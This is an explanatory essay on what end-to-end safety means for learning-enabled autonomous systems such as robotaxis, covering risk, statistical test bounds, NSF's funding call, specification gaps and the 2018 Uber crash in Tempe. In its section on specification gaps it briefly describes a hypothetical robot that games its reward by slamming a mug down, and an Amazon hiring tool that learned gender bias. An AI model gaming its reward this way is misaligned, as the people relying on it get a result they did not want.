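# End-to-end safety for autonomous systems: what the term should mean and how it could be measured

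## Background: learning-enabled systems and how engineers judge safety

End-to-end safety is a goal for machines that act without a human at the controls, such as driverless cars, robots and pilotless aircraft. It covers the whole machine, from the collection of its training data through its years of use and every later update. Machine learning makes this goal hard to reach. The program's behaviour is learned from examples by an algorithm instead of following rules written by a programmer.

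Engineers call a machine with at least one such component a learning-enabled system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses the term in a deliberately broad sense in its *Assured Autonomy* programme. It covers machines with a network that recognises pedestrians, a controller that learned by trial and error how hard to brake, or a learned model of how a vehicle moves. The rest of the machine may be ordinary hardware and hand-written code.

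### From camera image to brakes

A driverless taxi is moving along a city street at about 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars. The taxi's response starts with a camera. The robotaxi company Waymo fits its sixth-generation cars with 17-megapixel image sensors and a cleaning system that removes raindrops and grime (Waymo, 2026). Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, provide back-up where the camera's view is poor.

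At this point the image is only an array of numbers. A neural network turns it into a list of objects, in which the pedestrian has a bounding box, a label, a position, and usually a probability that the label is right. The software then predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds. For a pedestrian, the output might be a set of likely destinations and a probability of 0.99 that the true one is among them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls this probability well calibrated if pedestrians go to one of the listed destinations 99 per cent of the time.

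The planning software uses the predictions to generate a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed for each moment along it. Here, the trajectory stops the car before it reaches the pedestrian. Control software converts the trajectory into brake pressure, the car slows, and the next image shows the result. The cycle repeats several times a second.

Many designs include a separate checker that reviews the vehicle's plans before they are carried out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a checker that responds to each plan with "allow" or "intervene", and illustrates it with an invented log. In one entry, the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres per second, so about three seconds from contact, and the checker rightly intervenes. At 22.4 metres it intervenes needlessly (a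 false positive). At 20.9 metres it allows a plan that it should have stopped (a false negative). The false negative is the more obvious danger, but needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

These steps need not be separate programs. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry once built separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger models, but it still runs an independent check on every planned path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that some competitors increasingly rely on a single network to do the whole job. The executive was criticising rivals and is not a neutral source. Regardless of what rivals do, if a network goes straight from pixels to steering commands, engineers have no intermediate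 list of objects to inspect when something goes wrong.

### Four stages of a system's life

The camera-to-brake cycle takes a fraction of a second, but the software that runs it goes through four stages over a much longer period: data collection, training, deployment and adaptation.

Data collection produces a labelled dataset. Vehicles record sensor data, and people or automatic tools label the recordings, typically by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Developers keep a second dataset out of training and use it for testing. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to specify and collect the test data, so that anything the first team overlooked is not also missing from it.

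Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of these numbers, called parameters, to reduce the "loss", a score for the errors the model makes on the training examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a model with zero loss on its training images may fail on new ones. Developers then run the model on the held-back data to get a first set of test results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an extra step, in which the company trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run on a car and then uses them to train smaller "student" models that can. The student is the model that drives, so test results for the teacher are not enough to judge it.

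In deployment, the model runs inside a complete vehicle among real road users. This stage gives safety engineers a record of the sensor data, the software's commands, and what happened next. The record is far more useful if each entry includes the software version and driving conditions, because an assessor can then link each result to a specific system and circumstances.

Adaptation produces a new version of the system. In the cycle Waymo has published, software first flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better alternatives for those moments, adds them to the training data, retrains the system, tests it in simulation, and releases it once an internal safety review finds no unreasonable risk. The National Academies committee considers some cycle of this kind necessary for any machine that works in an open world, where it will keep encountering vehicles and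 objects that were not in any earlier dataset.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers give a few everyday words fixed meanings. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, property or the environment. If a taxi hits a pedestrian and breaks their leg, the broken leg is the harm. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a taxi heading for a pedestrian its software has failed to detect. Not every hazard ends in harm, since the pedestrian may jump back.

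Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. In its simplest form it is a product:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi scrapes a parked car once in 100,000 trips and seriously injures someone once in 10 million, and that engineers give these harms severities of 1 and 100. Multiplying probability by severity gives each a risk of 0.00001 per trip. Few people would treat the two risks as interchangeable, and the weight of 100 is a value judgement that can't be settled by measurement, so there is good reason to report severe and minor harms separately as well as in a combined figure. The National Academies committee, adapting its definition from an international standards guide, calls a system safe when its risk, which is never zero, is below the level that society tolerates in that setting.

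Any risk figure holds only for certain circumstances. A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, weather, traffic and other circumstances in which it is approved to work. A car might be approved only for freeways, by day and in good weather. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a failure rate also depends on how often each circumstance arises, which a list like this leaves out.

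Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training or test data. For instance, a detector trained on clear photographs of stop signs will have difficulty recognising them in much harsher conditions. Shift can happen even when a car stays within the operating conditions it was designed for, either because the training data covered some of those conditions thinly or because a rare situation has become common.

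### Written requirements and learned components

Classical safety engineering begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a machine could cause harm, estimate the risk of each, and write requirements that reduce those risks to a tolerable level. They then build every component to its requirements, test it against them, and assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the machine is safe enough for its use.

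A component learned from examples does not fit this method, because nobody can write down what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. The training examples replace the specification, and they are always incomplete, since no dataset contains every image a camera might capture. Inspecting the trained model does not help much, because nobody can find the missing case by reading a billion parameters. DARPA illustrated the difference with electronic brakes. Engineers can provide safety assurance for a brake that a driver operates by hand, but when the agency briefed researchers on its programme, engineers could not do so for one that acts on a trained network's output to avoid collisions.

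Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on testing, even though learned components fail in tests far more often than critical systems are allowed to. And a test campaign often shows only that no failures occurred in a certain number of trials.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car completes n trials without a failure. A trial could be a trip, a staged traffic scenario or a single decision by the checker, and a failure could be a crash or a near miss. Any conclusion about the failure rate applies only to the chosen kind of trial and failure. For example, a thousand trips without a crash do not establish an upper bound on the rate of near misses.

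Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one trial. The car then passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the largest value still in play satisfies

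(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 1,000 trials without a failure, it is 3/1,000, or about one failure in 333 trials. Solving the equation without the approximation gives 0.00299, which is almost the same. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

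The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n trials would finish without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, so the bound should not be read as an estimate of it. The bound also does not give a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/n, since calculating that probability would require some view of the car's reliability before the test. A test without failures does not rule out rates below the bound. For example, a car that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The rule can also be used to work out how large a test must be. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in a million trips, a developer needs about three million trips without a failure.

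Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the next. A thousand successive camera frames from one quiet street amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials, and trips can have the same problem. Suppose the 1,000 trips consist of 100 routes driven ten times each, and that a car that gets through a route once always gets through it again. The record then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 3/1,000 to 3/100.

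Salako and Muhammad calculated how doubt about independence affects confidence in a claim that a checker errs in no more than one decision in 100. They allowed some probability that each outcome depends on the one before, and took the worst case among all the prior beliefs that fit the assessor's evidence. As failure-free decisions accumulated, confidence in the claim rose at first. It then fell towards zero, because a mediocre checker would also produce a very long failure-free run in persistently easy conditions. The method is conservative by design. It implies that a longer record cannot by itself resolve doubt about whether the trials were independent, not that extra data is harmful.

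Unchanged conditions keep p constant throughout the test and allow an assessor to apply the bound to future trips. Suppose a car fails on one dry trip in 100,000 and one wet trip in 1,000. In a city where 5 per cent of trips are wet, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 6 failures in 100,000 trips. In a city where 30 per cent of trips are wet, the rate is about 31 in 100,000. The software is the same and rain is within the operating conditions in both cities, but the failure rate is about five times as high in the second, so a bound from the first city may be false there.

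Software updates can change p, and so can the weather. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a useful approximation in practice, but warn that updates and changing surroundings can make it invalid. Salako and Muhammad are stricter and would apply their own results only between significant updates or changes of environment, unless the model accounts for the change. So when developers retrain a fleet's software on its own driving records, the n in 3/n should, strictly speaking, count only the driving done by one version of the software.

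## What end-to-end safety should mean

Engineers use the phrase "end-to-end safety" in at least four senses, and a claim can be true in one sense but false in another. The phrase can refer to a control loop, a product's whole life, a guarantee about a complete machine, or the design of a single neural network.

### Four uses of the phrase

In control engineering, the ends are the sensor and the actuator, the part that changes the machine's motion, such as a brake. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, want engineers to analyse safety from one end to the other, including the physical vehicle, because what the brakes do changes what the camera sees next. Sensor noise is one of their examples. Measuring how noise affects the pedestrian detector is only part of the job, since the same noise may be harmless when the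 car is already slowing and deadly when it hides a pedestrian for half a second at full speed. They also want the analysis to extend down from the algorithm to the software and the chip, because a correct detection is no use if it arrives too late to brake.

Nikolai Matni, who works on learning and control at the University of Pennsylvania, uses "end-to-end" differently, to mean from design to deployment. He told Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, that some people instead use the term for a guarantee that covers the full system. Before release, the Pennsylvania team trains a four-legged robot against the dangers it can foresee. After release, software monitors for situations outside the training, balances caution against the chance to learn more, and sends its findings to the designers for the next version. Matni is "okay with losing a few robots"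 in the process. A taxi company could not accept losing passengers, so the loop needs more protection on a public road than in a robotics laboratory.

A guarantee for the whole system quantifies the machine's behaviour and lists the assumptions behind the number. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a four-legged robot that walks among chairs in rooms it has never seen. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs, but some boxes are too small or in the wrong place. The team collects sample rooms, say 400, in which it knows the chairs' true positions. For each room, it calculates how much the network's boxes must be enlarged to cover every chair from every viewpoint (in practice, from a fixed sample of viewpoints). It then ranks these figures and picks an enlargement big enough for nearly all the rooms. To allow failures in 5 per cent of new rooms,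 the basic recipe would take the 381st smallest of the 400 figures. The team uses a slightly stricter cut-off so that the 5 per cent limit holds with 99 per cent probability over the random draw of sample rooms.

The method has to cover the worst viewpoint because larger boxes change the robot's route, and a new route shows it the chairs from new angles. When the team calibrated for the average viewpoint instead, the robot missed obstacles more often than the limit allowed, at every limit the team tried. With the worst-case boxes and a planner that rejects unsafe moves, the result is

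P(collision in a new room) ≤ ε

where ε is a failure rate that the user chooses. The guarantee assumes that the chairs stay still and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the sample rooms.

Other proofs rest on more abstract assumptions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) assumes that there is a perfect perception system and controller that would keep the machine within a set of safe states whenever it starts in one of them. The proof does not cover a car that is already going too fast to stop, because that state lies outside any such set.

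In much of the machine-learning literature, "end-to-end" describes only an architecture, in which one network turns sensor input into a driving action, so an end-to-end network can still be unsafe. A survey of these networks, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), concludes that the public evidence for their safety is still mostly benchmark scores, with few formal guarantees. Companies sometimes mix the senses of the term. In one sentence of a brief for its Halos safety system, the chip company NVIDIA offers tools for developing vehicles safely "from cloud to car", which is close to Matni's meaning, and calls the driving models "end-to-end", which describes their architecture.

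Car electronics has a similar-sounding term, "end-to-end protection", which means checking messages for transmission errors. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification*, a standard for car software, has the sender add control data, such as a counter and a checksum, to each safety-related message so that the receiver can detect losses, delays, repeats and corruption. If the pedestrian detector wrongly reports an empty road, the message still passes these checks as long as it arrives intact.

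### The older end-to-end argument

Computer scientists have argued since the early 1980s that only the endpoints of a system can fully check some of its properties. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) uses the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread the file, a program may garble it in memory, the network may drop a packet, and either computer may crash. Engineers could make each step more reliable, but a check inside one step will not catch an error that another step introduces. In the paper's solution, B reads the finished copy back from its own disk, computes a checksum and sends it to A. A compares it with the checksum of the original and starts again if the two differ. With that check in place, a more reliable network saves some retries but does not affect whether the final copy is right.

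A network at MIT showed what happens without such a check. It verified each packet on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed their data was safe. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data within its memory, where the packet checksum gave no protection. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings.

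The argument partly applies to driving. Every component of a robotaxi can pass its own test while the car still does something dangerous, so somebody has to check the whole car in traffic. Component tests then make end-to-end failures rarer, as a reliable network does in Saltzer and colleagues' argument.

But in driving, the check has to come before the harm, because a collision cannot be undone the way a failed file transfer can be repeated. This puts a much heavier burden on the components. A transferred file can also be checked against the original on computer A. A drive has no such reference, and a trip that ended without a crash may just have been lucky.

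Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn that identifying the ends takes care. In a live phone call the ends are two people, and if a word drops out, one can ask the other to repeat it. Someone listening to a recorded message cannot ask, so accuracy along the way matters more. Driving is closer to the recording, because the person at the far end may be a pedestrian who never agreed to check anything. Moors's later *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* makes trust an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs. By that criterion, people on the street should not be responsible for catching a robotaxi's errors.

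### What the National Science Foundation asked for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) turned the phrase into a condition of funding. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals in partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years. Every proposal had to:

- discuss the learned components and explain why they suit the system;
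- state in plain English what end-to-end safety means for that system, either mathematically, with error bounds, or empirically;
- justify why those safety properties are critical to it;
- identify the assumptions about the environment under which the properties hold;
- provide automated, semi-automated or interactive techniques for establishing how far the system has the properties;
- validate the techniques through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems, which could be small-scale ones.

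NSF would also count the programme itself as a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems are safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and could back the explanation with rigorous evidence that each system meets a precise specification. Asking for both is sensible because a proof that nobody can explain may be about the wrong property, and without evidence there is little reason to trust the explanation.

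The call asked for more precision than most uses of the phrase, but it did not ask applicants to say how long a guarantee lasts, which software versions it covers, or whether the people who support the machine count as part of the system. It also excluded research that improves safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, and research on defending systems against attackers.

In the first round NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, and the winners used "end-to-end" in different senses. Matni's team meant design and deployment. According to Tucker in a university article, a group led from the University of Illinois planned to ensure end-to-end safety by switching control between high-performance learned components and simpler parts that engineers can vouch for. The summary of Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*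 treats safety as a property of the combined behaviour of several learned components and the physical world. That project aims to give both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure. NSF has since archived the funding call.

Grant-holders and other researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025, and one of their four working groups tried to define safety. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), no single concise definition exists. The participants sorted the definitions they had discussed into three types:

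- Safety with respect to system states means that the machine stays out of bad situations. The situation may be precise, as when a car must never exceed the speed limit, or as vague as "bad things do not happen".
- Safety with respect to adversaries means that the machine withstands deliberate interference, such as tampering with its inputs.
- Safety with respect to people means that those who deal with the machine can understand what it will do and where its limits lie. On this view a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe.

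The category concerning people stretches the meaning of "safety" a long way. How safe pedestrians feel near a car may not match how often it hits people, so it seems better to measure perception and injuries separately. The category concerning adversaries covers attacks, which NSF had excluded from its own call. A working definition for driving would naturally start with the state of the system and treat attacks and public trust as separate requirements.

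The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance, and one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all share a flaw in their decision-making. They also thought it crucial to make a model's assumptions explicit, because a system can fail when those assumptions are false in practice.

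### A working definition

If the meaning of safety depends on context, a general definition can do little more than list what the context has to supply. The following definition combines NSF's requirements, the robot guarantee of Dixit and colleagues, Matni's concern with the whole life of a system, and a critique of industry standards from Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). None of these sources states it in this form.

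> A learning-enabled system has end-to-end safety if evidence supports, at a stated confidence, the claim that the whole system within a stated boundary causes a stated harm at or below a tolerated rate. The claim must hold in stated operating conditions, over a stated period, and for every software version that runs during that period.

In symbols, the claim is that

risk(v, d) ≤ r

for every version v and every mix of conditions d that the claim covers, where r is the tolerated risk. The confidence is a separate number. It describes how strongly the evidence supports the inequality, while r describes how much harm the inequality permits. The requirement to cover every mix of conditions follows a proposal by the National Academies committee, which wants developers to hold risk below a tolerance across a range of possible scenario frequencies. A robotaxi that meets its limit in a dry city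 but exceeds it in a wet one would fail a claim that covers both.

The definition leaves six blanks. Dixit and colleagues fill in all of them, though for a much easier task than driving.

| The claim must name | Dixit and colleagues' robot | An invented robotaxi claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Collision with an obstacle | Collision that puts anyone in hospital, inside or outside the car |
| System boundary | Sensor, perception network, planner and robot | Car, maps, phone link and remote staff |
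| Operating conditions | Indoor rooms with fixed obstacles, from the same distribution as the sample rooms | Mapped streets of one city in any weather but snow, plus the car's response if snow begins |
| Period and versions | One run of fixed length, with the calibrated network | Twelve months, with every version released in that time |
| Tolerated risk | ε, which the user chooses | One such collision in a million trips |
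| Confidence | 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

By the 3/n rule, each version would need to complete about three million clean trips before driving data alone could support the robotaxi claim. The developer therefore needs some further argument for versions that do not exist yet.

The system boundary for a safety claim should include the equipment and people outside a driverless car that the car depends on. Koopman and Widen treat the vehicle and its runtime support infrastructure as one item. They mention a line of robotaxis that came to a standstill in San Francisco, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the phone network. If the boundary included only the car, the phone link would fall outside it and nobody's safety claim would cover the failure. Remote staff belong inside the boundary for the same reason, since the car's safety depends on their answers when it requests help.

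Safety standards tend to limit a claim to a defined environment, a practice Koopman and Widen disagree with. It works for an aircraft with a pilot who can refuse to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has to enforce the limit itself, and a sudden downpour may push it outside its approved conditions without warning. They therefore drop the defined environment from their definition of a safety case. The working definition keeps it, because nobody can collect evidence about every environment, but addresses their concern by requiring the claim to cover what the car does as it leaves its approved conditions.

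### Three hard cases

A car that never leaves its garage would easily meet a safety claim stated per year, while a claim stated per trip would be empty because the car makes no trips. The definition has no good way to exclude such a car, and perhaps it should not try. Usefulness is a separate requirement that should be stated alongside the safety claim. Dixit and colleagues use one cost function for safety and another for the task. They report up to 40 per cent more safety than the methods they compared against, with a modest fall in completed tasks. Without the task-completion figure, a reader could not tell whether the robot had improved or only become more cautious. Participants in the NSF workshop worried that a system built around exaggerated worst cases may become so cautious that it is less safe.

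The second case is a system that is safe only at launch. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the programme wanted software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt to the data". Suppose a robotaxi meets its limit on the first day and a retrained version exceeds it in month three. The developer's claim about the first version was true, but it was not a claim of end-to-end safety because it covered only one of the versions the public rode in. A developer could try to get around this by writing "one day" in the blank for the period. The definition cannot prevent that, but a regulator could see that the claim covered only one day. Current practice makes the problem easier to overlook. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry presumes a vehicle to be safe once it enters series production and treats any later defect as a fault in the development process. They would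 instead have safety engineering continue throughout the system's life.

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine is harder to judge. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, but a delay puts people at risk who may be several streets away. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road-vehicle systems, covers only harm from behaviour that departs from the design. A car designed to stop under uncertainty has not malfunctioned when it does so. ISO 21448 extends the analysis to incomplete requirements and technical limitations, though Koopman and Widen find that it still concentrates on crashes. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment,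 but it lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means.

The working definition handles the fire engine case by separating whose actions a claim covers from who can be harmed. The system boundary limits only the first, so a claim that names "delay to an emergency vehicle" as a harm covers a patient on the far side of the city. The robotaxi claim in the table does not name this harm, so a car could block fire engines every day and still satisfy it. A developer could add a second claim for delays or, as Koopman and Widen prefer, a flat rule. Such a rule might require the car to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

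It also matters whether a claim counts all victims together. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The technology would satisfy a claim about total deaths, but many people would still object to it. Separate claims for pedestrians and passengers would reveal the problem. No claim can cover every possible harm, though. Koopman and Widen also count the danger of drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. That effect may be real, but a developer can hardly measure it from the fleet's own records, so the developer should state that the claim excludes it.

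### Whether evidence could refute such a claim

A sceptic may object that "end-to-end safety" is too broad to be falsifiable. If it covers the whole machine, its whole life and everyone it might affect, no single observation counts against it. After each crash, the developer can reply that the weather was unusual, that the software has changed since, or that another driver was to blame. The objection is right about the bare phrase, because "Our cars are end-to-end safe" is compatible with almost any accident record.

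It is much weaker against a claim with the six blanks filled in. If a fleet's true rate were at the invented limit of one serious collision in a million trips, and collisions were independent, five or more would occur in the first million trips less than 0.4 per cent of the time. A fleet with that record has very probably broken its claim, and the developer cannot use a software change as an excuse, because the claim covered every version.

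The developer's remaining way out is to say that an assumption failed. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe how a guarantee passes from a mathematical model to the world:

Ĝ(m, x) and A(w, e, m, x) ⇒ G(w, e)

Here Ĝ is the guarantee proved for a model m with prepared data x, A is the set of assumptions, and G is the guarantee for a real system w in its environment e. For the robot among the chairs, x is the set of sample rooms and A includes the assumption that the chairs stay still. If someone moves a chair and the robot walks into it, A is false, so the collision does not refute the proof. This would be a serious loophole if the developer alone could judge whether A had held. Li and colleagues' definition closes it by requiring every assumption to be falsifiable too. The assumption about the chairs is falsifiable because anyone with a video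 of the room can see whether one moved. Their survey excluded statements that can't be checked this way, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

The survey also suggests the sceptic has a point about current practice. In 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, Li and colleagues found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Researchers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks explicitly. Those are the parts of a driverless car most likely to behave in ways its designers didn't expect. Filling in the six blanks will therefore help only if the developer does it before the results come in, and in terms an outsider can check.

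Refuting a claim can be far easier than confirming it. Confirming by driving alone that a system has at most one fatal collision per billion trips would take about three billion trips without a fatal collision. Two fatal collisions in the first ten million trips would be enough to reject the claim.

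## Designed behaviour, actual behaviour and the gap between them

When a system fails to meet its safety claim, engineers need to find the source of the failure before they can repair it. They may have written the wrong requirements, the software may have learned something other than what they required, or the finished machine may behave differently on the road than it did in testing.

### Four things that can differ

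The people who commission a hypothetical robotaxi want it never to hit anyone who steps into the road. Its engineers write a requirement that it give way to pedestrians on crosswalks. They train a network on thousands of pictures of people at crosswalks, and the network learns to rely on the painted stripes as much as on the people. On a street where the paint has worn away, the car drives on while someone is crossing. What people wanted, what the engineers required, what the network learned and what the car did all differ.

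*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want and what the requirements specify. By analogy, a learning gap separates the requirements from what the system has learned, and an operating gap separates what it has learned from what the whole machine does in use. The learning and operating gaps together make up the behaviour gap, the difference between designed and actual behaviour. The behaviour gap does not include the semantic gap, so a system can have no behaviour gap and still do something nobody wanted.

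What a system has learned is the hardest of the four to observe. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes a software agent that learns by trial and error to reach a goal square on a grid. The programmer may conclude that the agent has learned to find the goal, when it has learned only to find a green square. If the goal is always green, both rules produce the same behaviour, and a tester can tell them apart only by changing the colour. Actual behaviour covers only the inputs a system has met so far, while the learned function also covers those it has yet to meet.

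*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) instead uses a three-way split that Ortega and Maini of the AI company DeepMind set out in 2018. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer builds in, which might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. This formula has no penalty for breaking the mug itself, so a robot could score well by slamming the mug down in the right spot.

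The revealed specification does not separate what a system has learned from what happens to it in use, a distinction that matters for a car. A network that never learned to recognise cyclists and a good network behind a muddy lens may miss the same cyclist, but a developer would fix the first with training data and the second with a lens wiper.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, names two causes of danger in a vehicle without faults. One is an insufficiency of specification, in the requirements for the vehicle or one of its parts. The other is a performance insufficiency, such as a camera system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly. Either can have no effect until a "triggering condition", such as an unusual scene or a driver's foreseeable misuse, activates it. Insufficiencies of specification correspond roughly to the semantic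 gap, and performance insufficiencies to the learning and operating gaps. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision, so the standard's terms may change.

Burton and colleagues focus on why the semantic gap is so wide for autonomous machines. City streets are too varied and changeable for anyone to describe completely, and the systems that drive on them are complex and hard to predict. These systems also make decisions that once relied on drivers' judgement, which was never written down as requirements. Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the car to mapped streets or having it pull over in uncertain situations, but each restriction removes some of what people wanted from the car.

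### Training data as part of the specification

Rudner and Toner's design specification is a formula inside a learning algorithm, whereas the specification in ISO 21448 is an engineering document. A driverless car has both, as well as training data, which the National Academies committee regards as the specification of a learned component. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cite the slogan "data is the new specification" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. An engineer who wants a detector to find pedestrians at night adds night-time pictures to the training set, much as they would add a line to the requirements for hand-written code.

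Data make an awkward specification because their labels can contradict each other. If one labeller marks a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another marks her as a cyclist, no network can match both labels. Bensalem and colleagues point out that such disagreements leave an error that training cannot remove, although better data collection can reduce it.

A system can also learn behaviour from its training data that its developers did not intend. Rudner and Toner recount how Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants on the résumés of people it had already hired. Those résumés contained most of the information the tool needed to favour strong candidates, but they also reflected the gender imbalance in Amazon's hiring, and the tool learned from them to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". A car that learns from recordings of human drivers could pick up their speeding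 in the same way, which is one reason the National Academies committee wants developers to test learned components for spurious correlations.

In an end-to-end system, the word "designed" is ambiguous. Developers design the data collection, the loss and the structure of the network, but nobody designs the network's output for a particular image. If the designed behaviour were defined as whatever the data imply, developers could close the behaviour gap by collecting less data. For example, a car trained only on pedestrians at crosswalks might have no gap when it hit a pedestrian somewhere else, because nothing in its data covered the case.

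The term "designed behaviour" is better reserved for what developers have put in writing, including their requirements for the data. The National Academies committee wants these requirements to state how much data a component needs and how the data must vary. Data for a pedestrian detector, for example, might need to vary in lighting, clothing and position on the road. An assessor can then check both the dataset and the trained system against what the developers wrote.

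Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap remains, in a different form, when developers use machine learning. A network can learn a task that nobody can fully specify, but developers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches what people wanted. In their example, a detector gives an 83 per cent probability that part of an image shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign.

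### The Tempe crash

Unstable labels of this kind played a part in the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's records. The table condenses its account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

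| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
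| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Warning sound, plan to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The software had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses.

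The changing labels belong to the learning gap, because the software had a category for pedestrians and should have put the woman in it, but never did. A design rule made this error far more serious. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software treated her as an object with no history of movement. This rule belongs to the semantic gap, because the software was working as designed even though nobody wanted a car to work that way.

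The semantic gap also includes Uber's failure to require its software to provide for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If the software continuously labelled someone as a pedestrian, it could predict such a crossing from their movement, but it could not assign them the goal of crossing there. This hazard was predictable, so it does not fit Burton and colleagues' explanation that the semantic gap comes from the unpredictability of the world. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate them.

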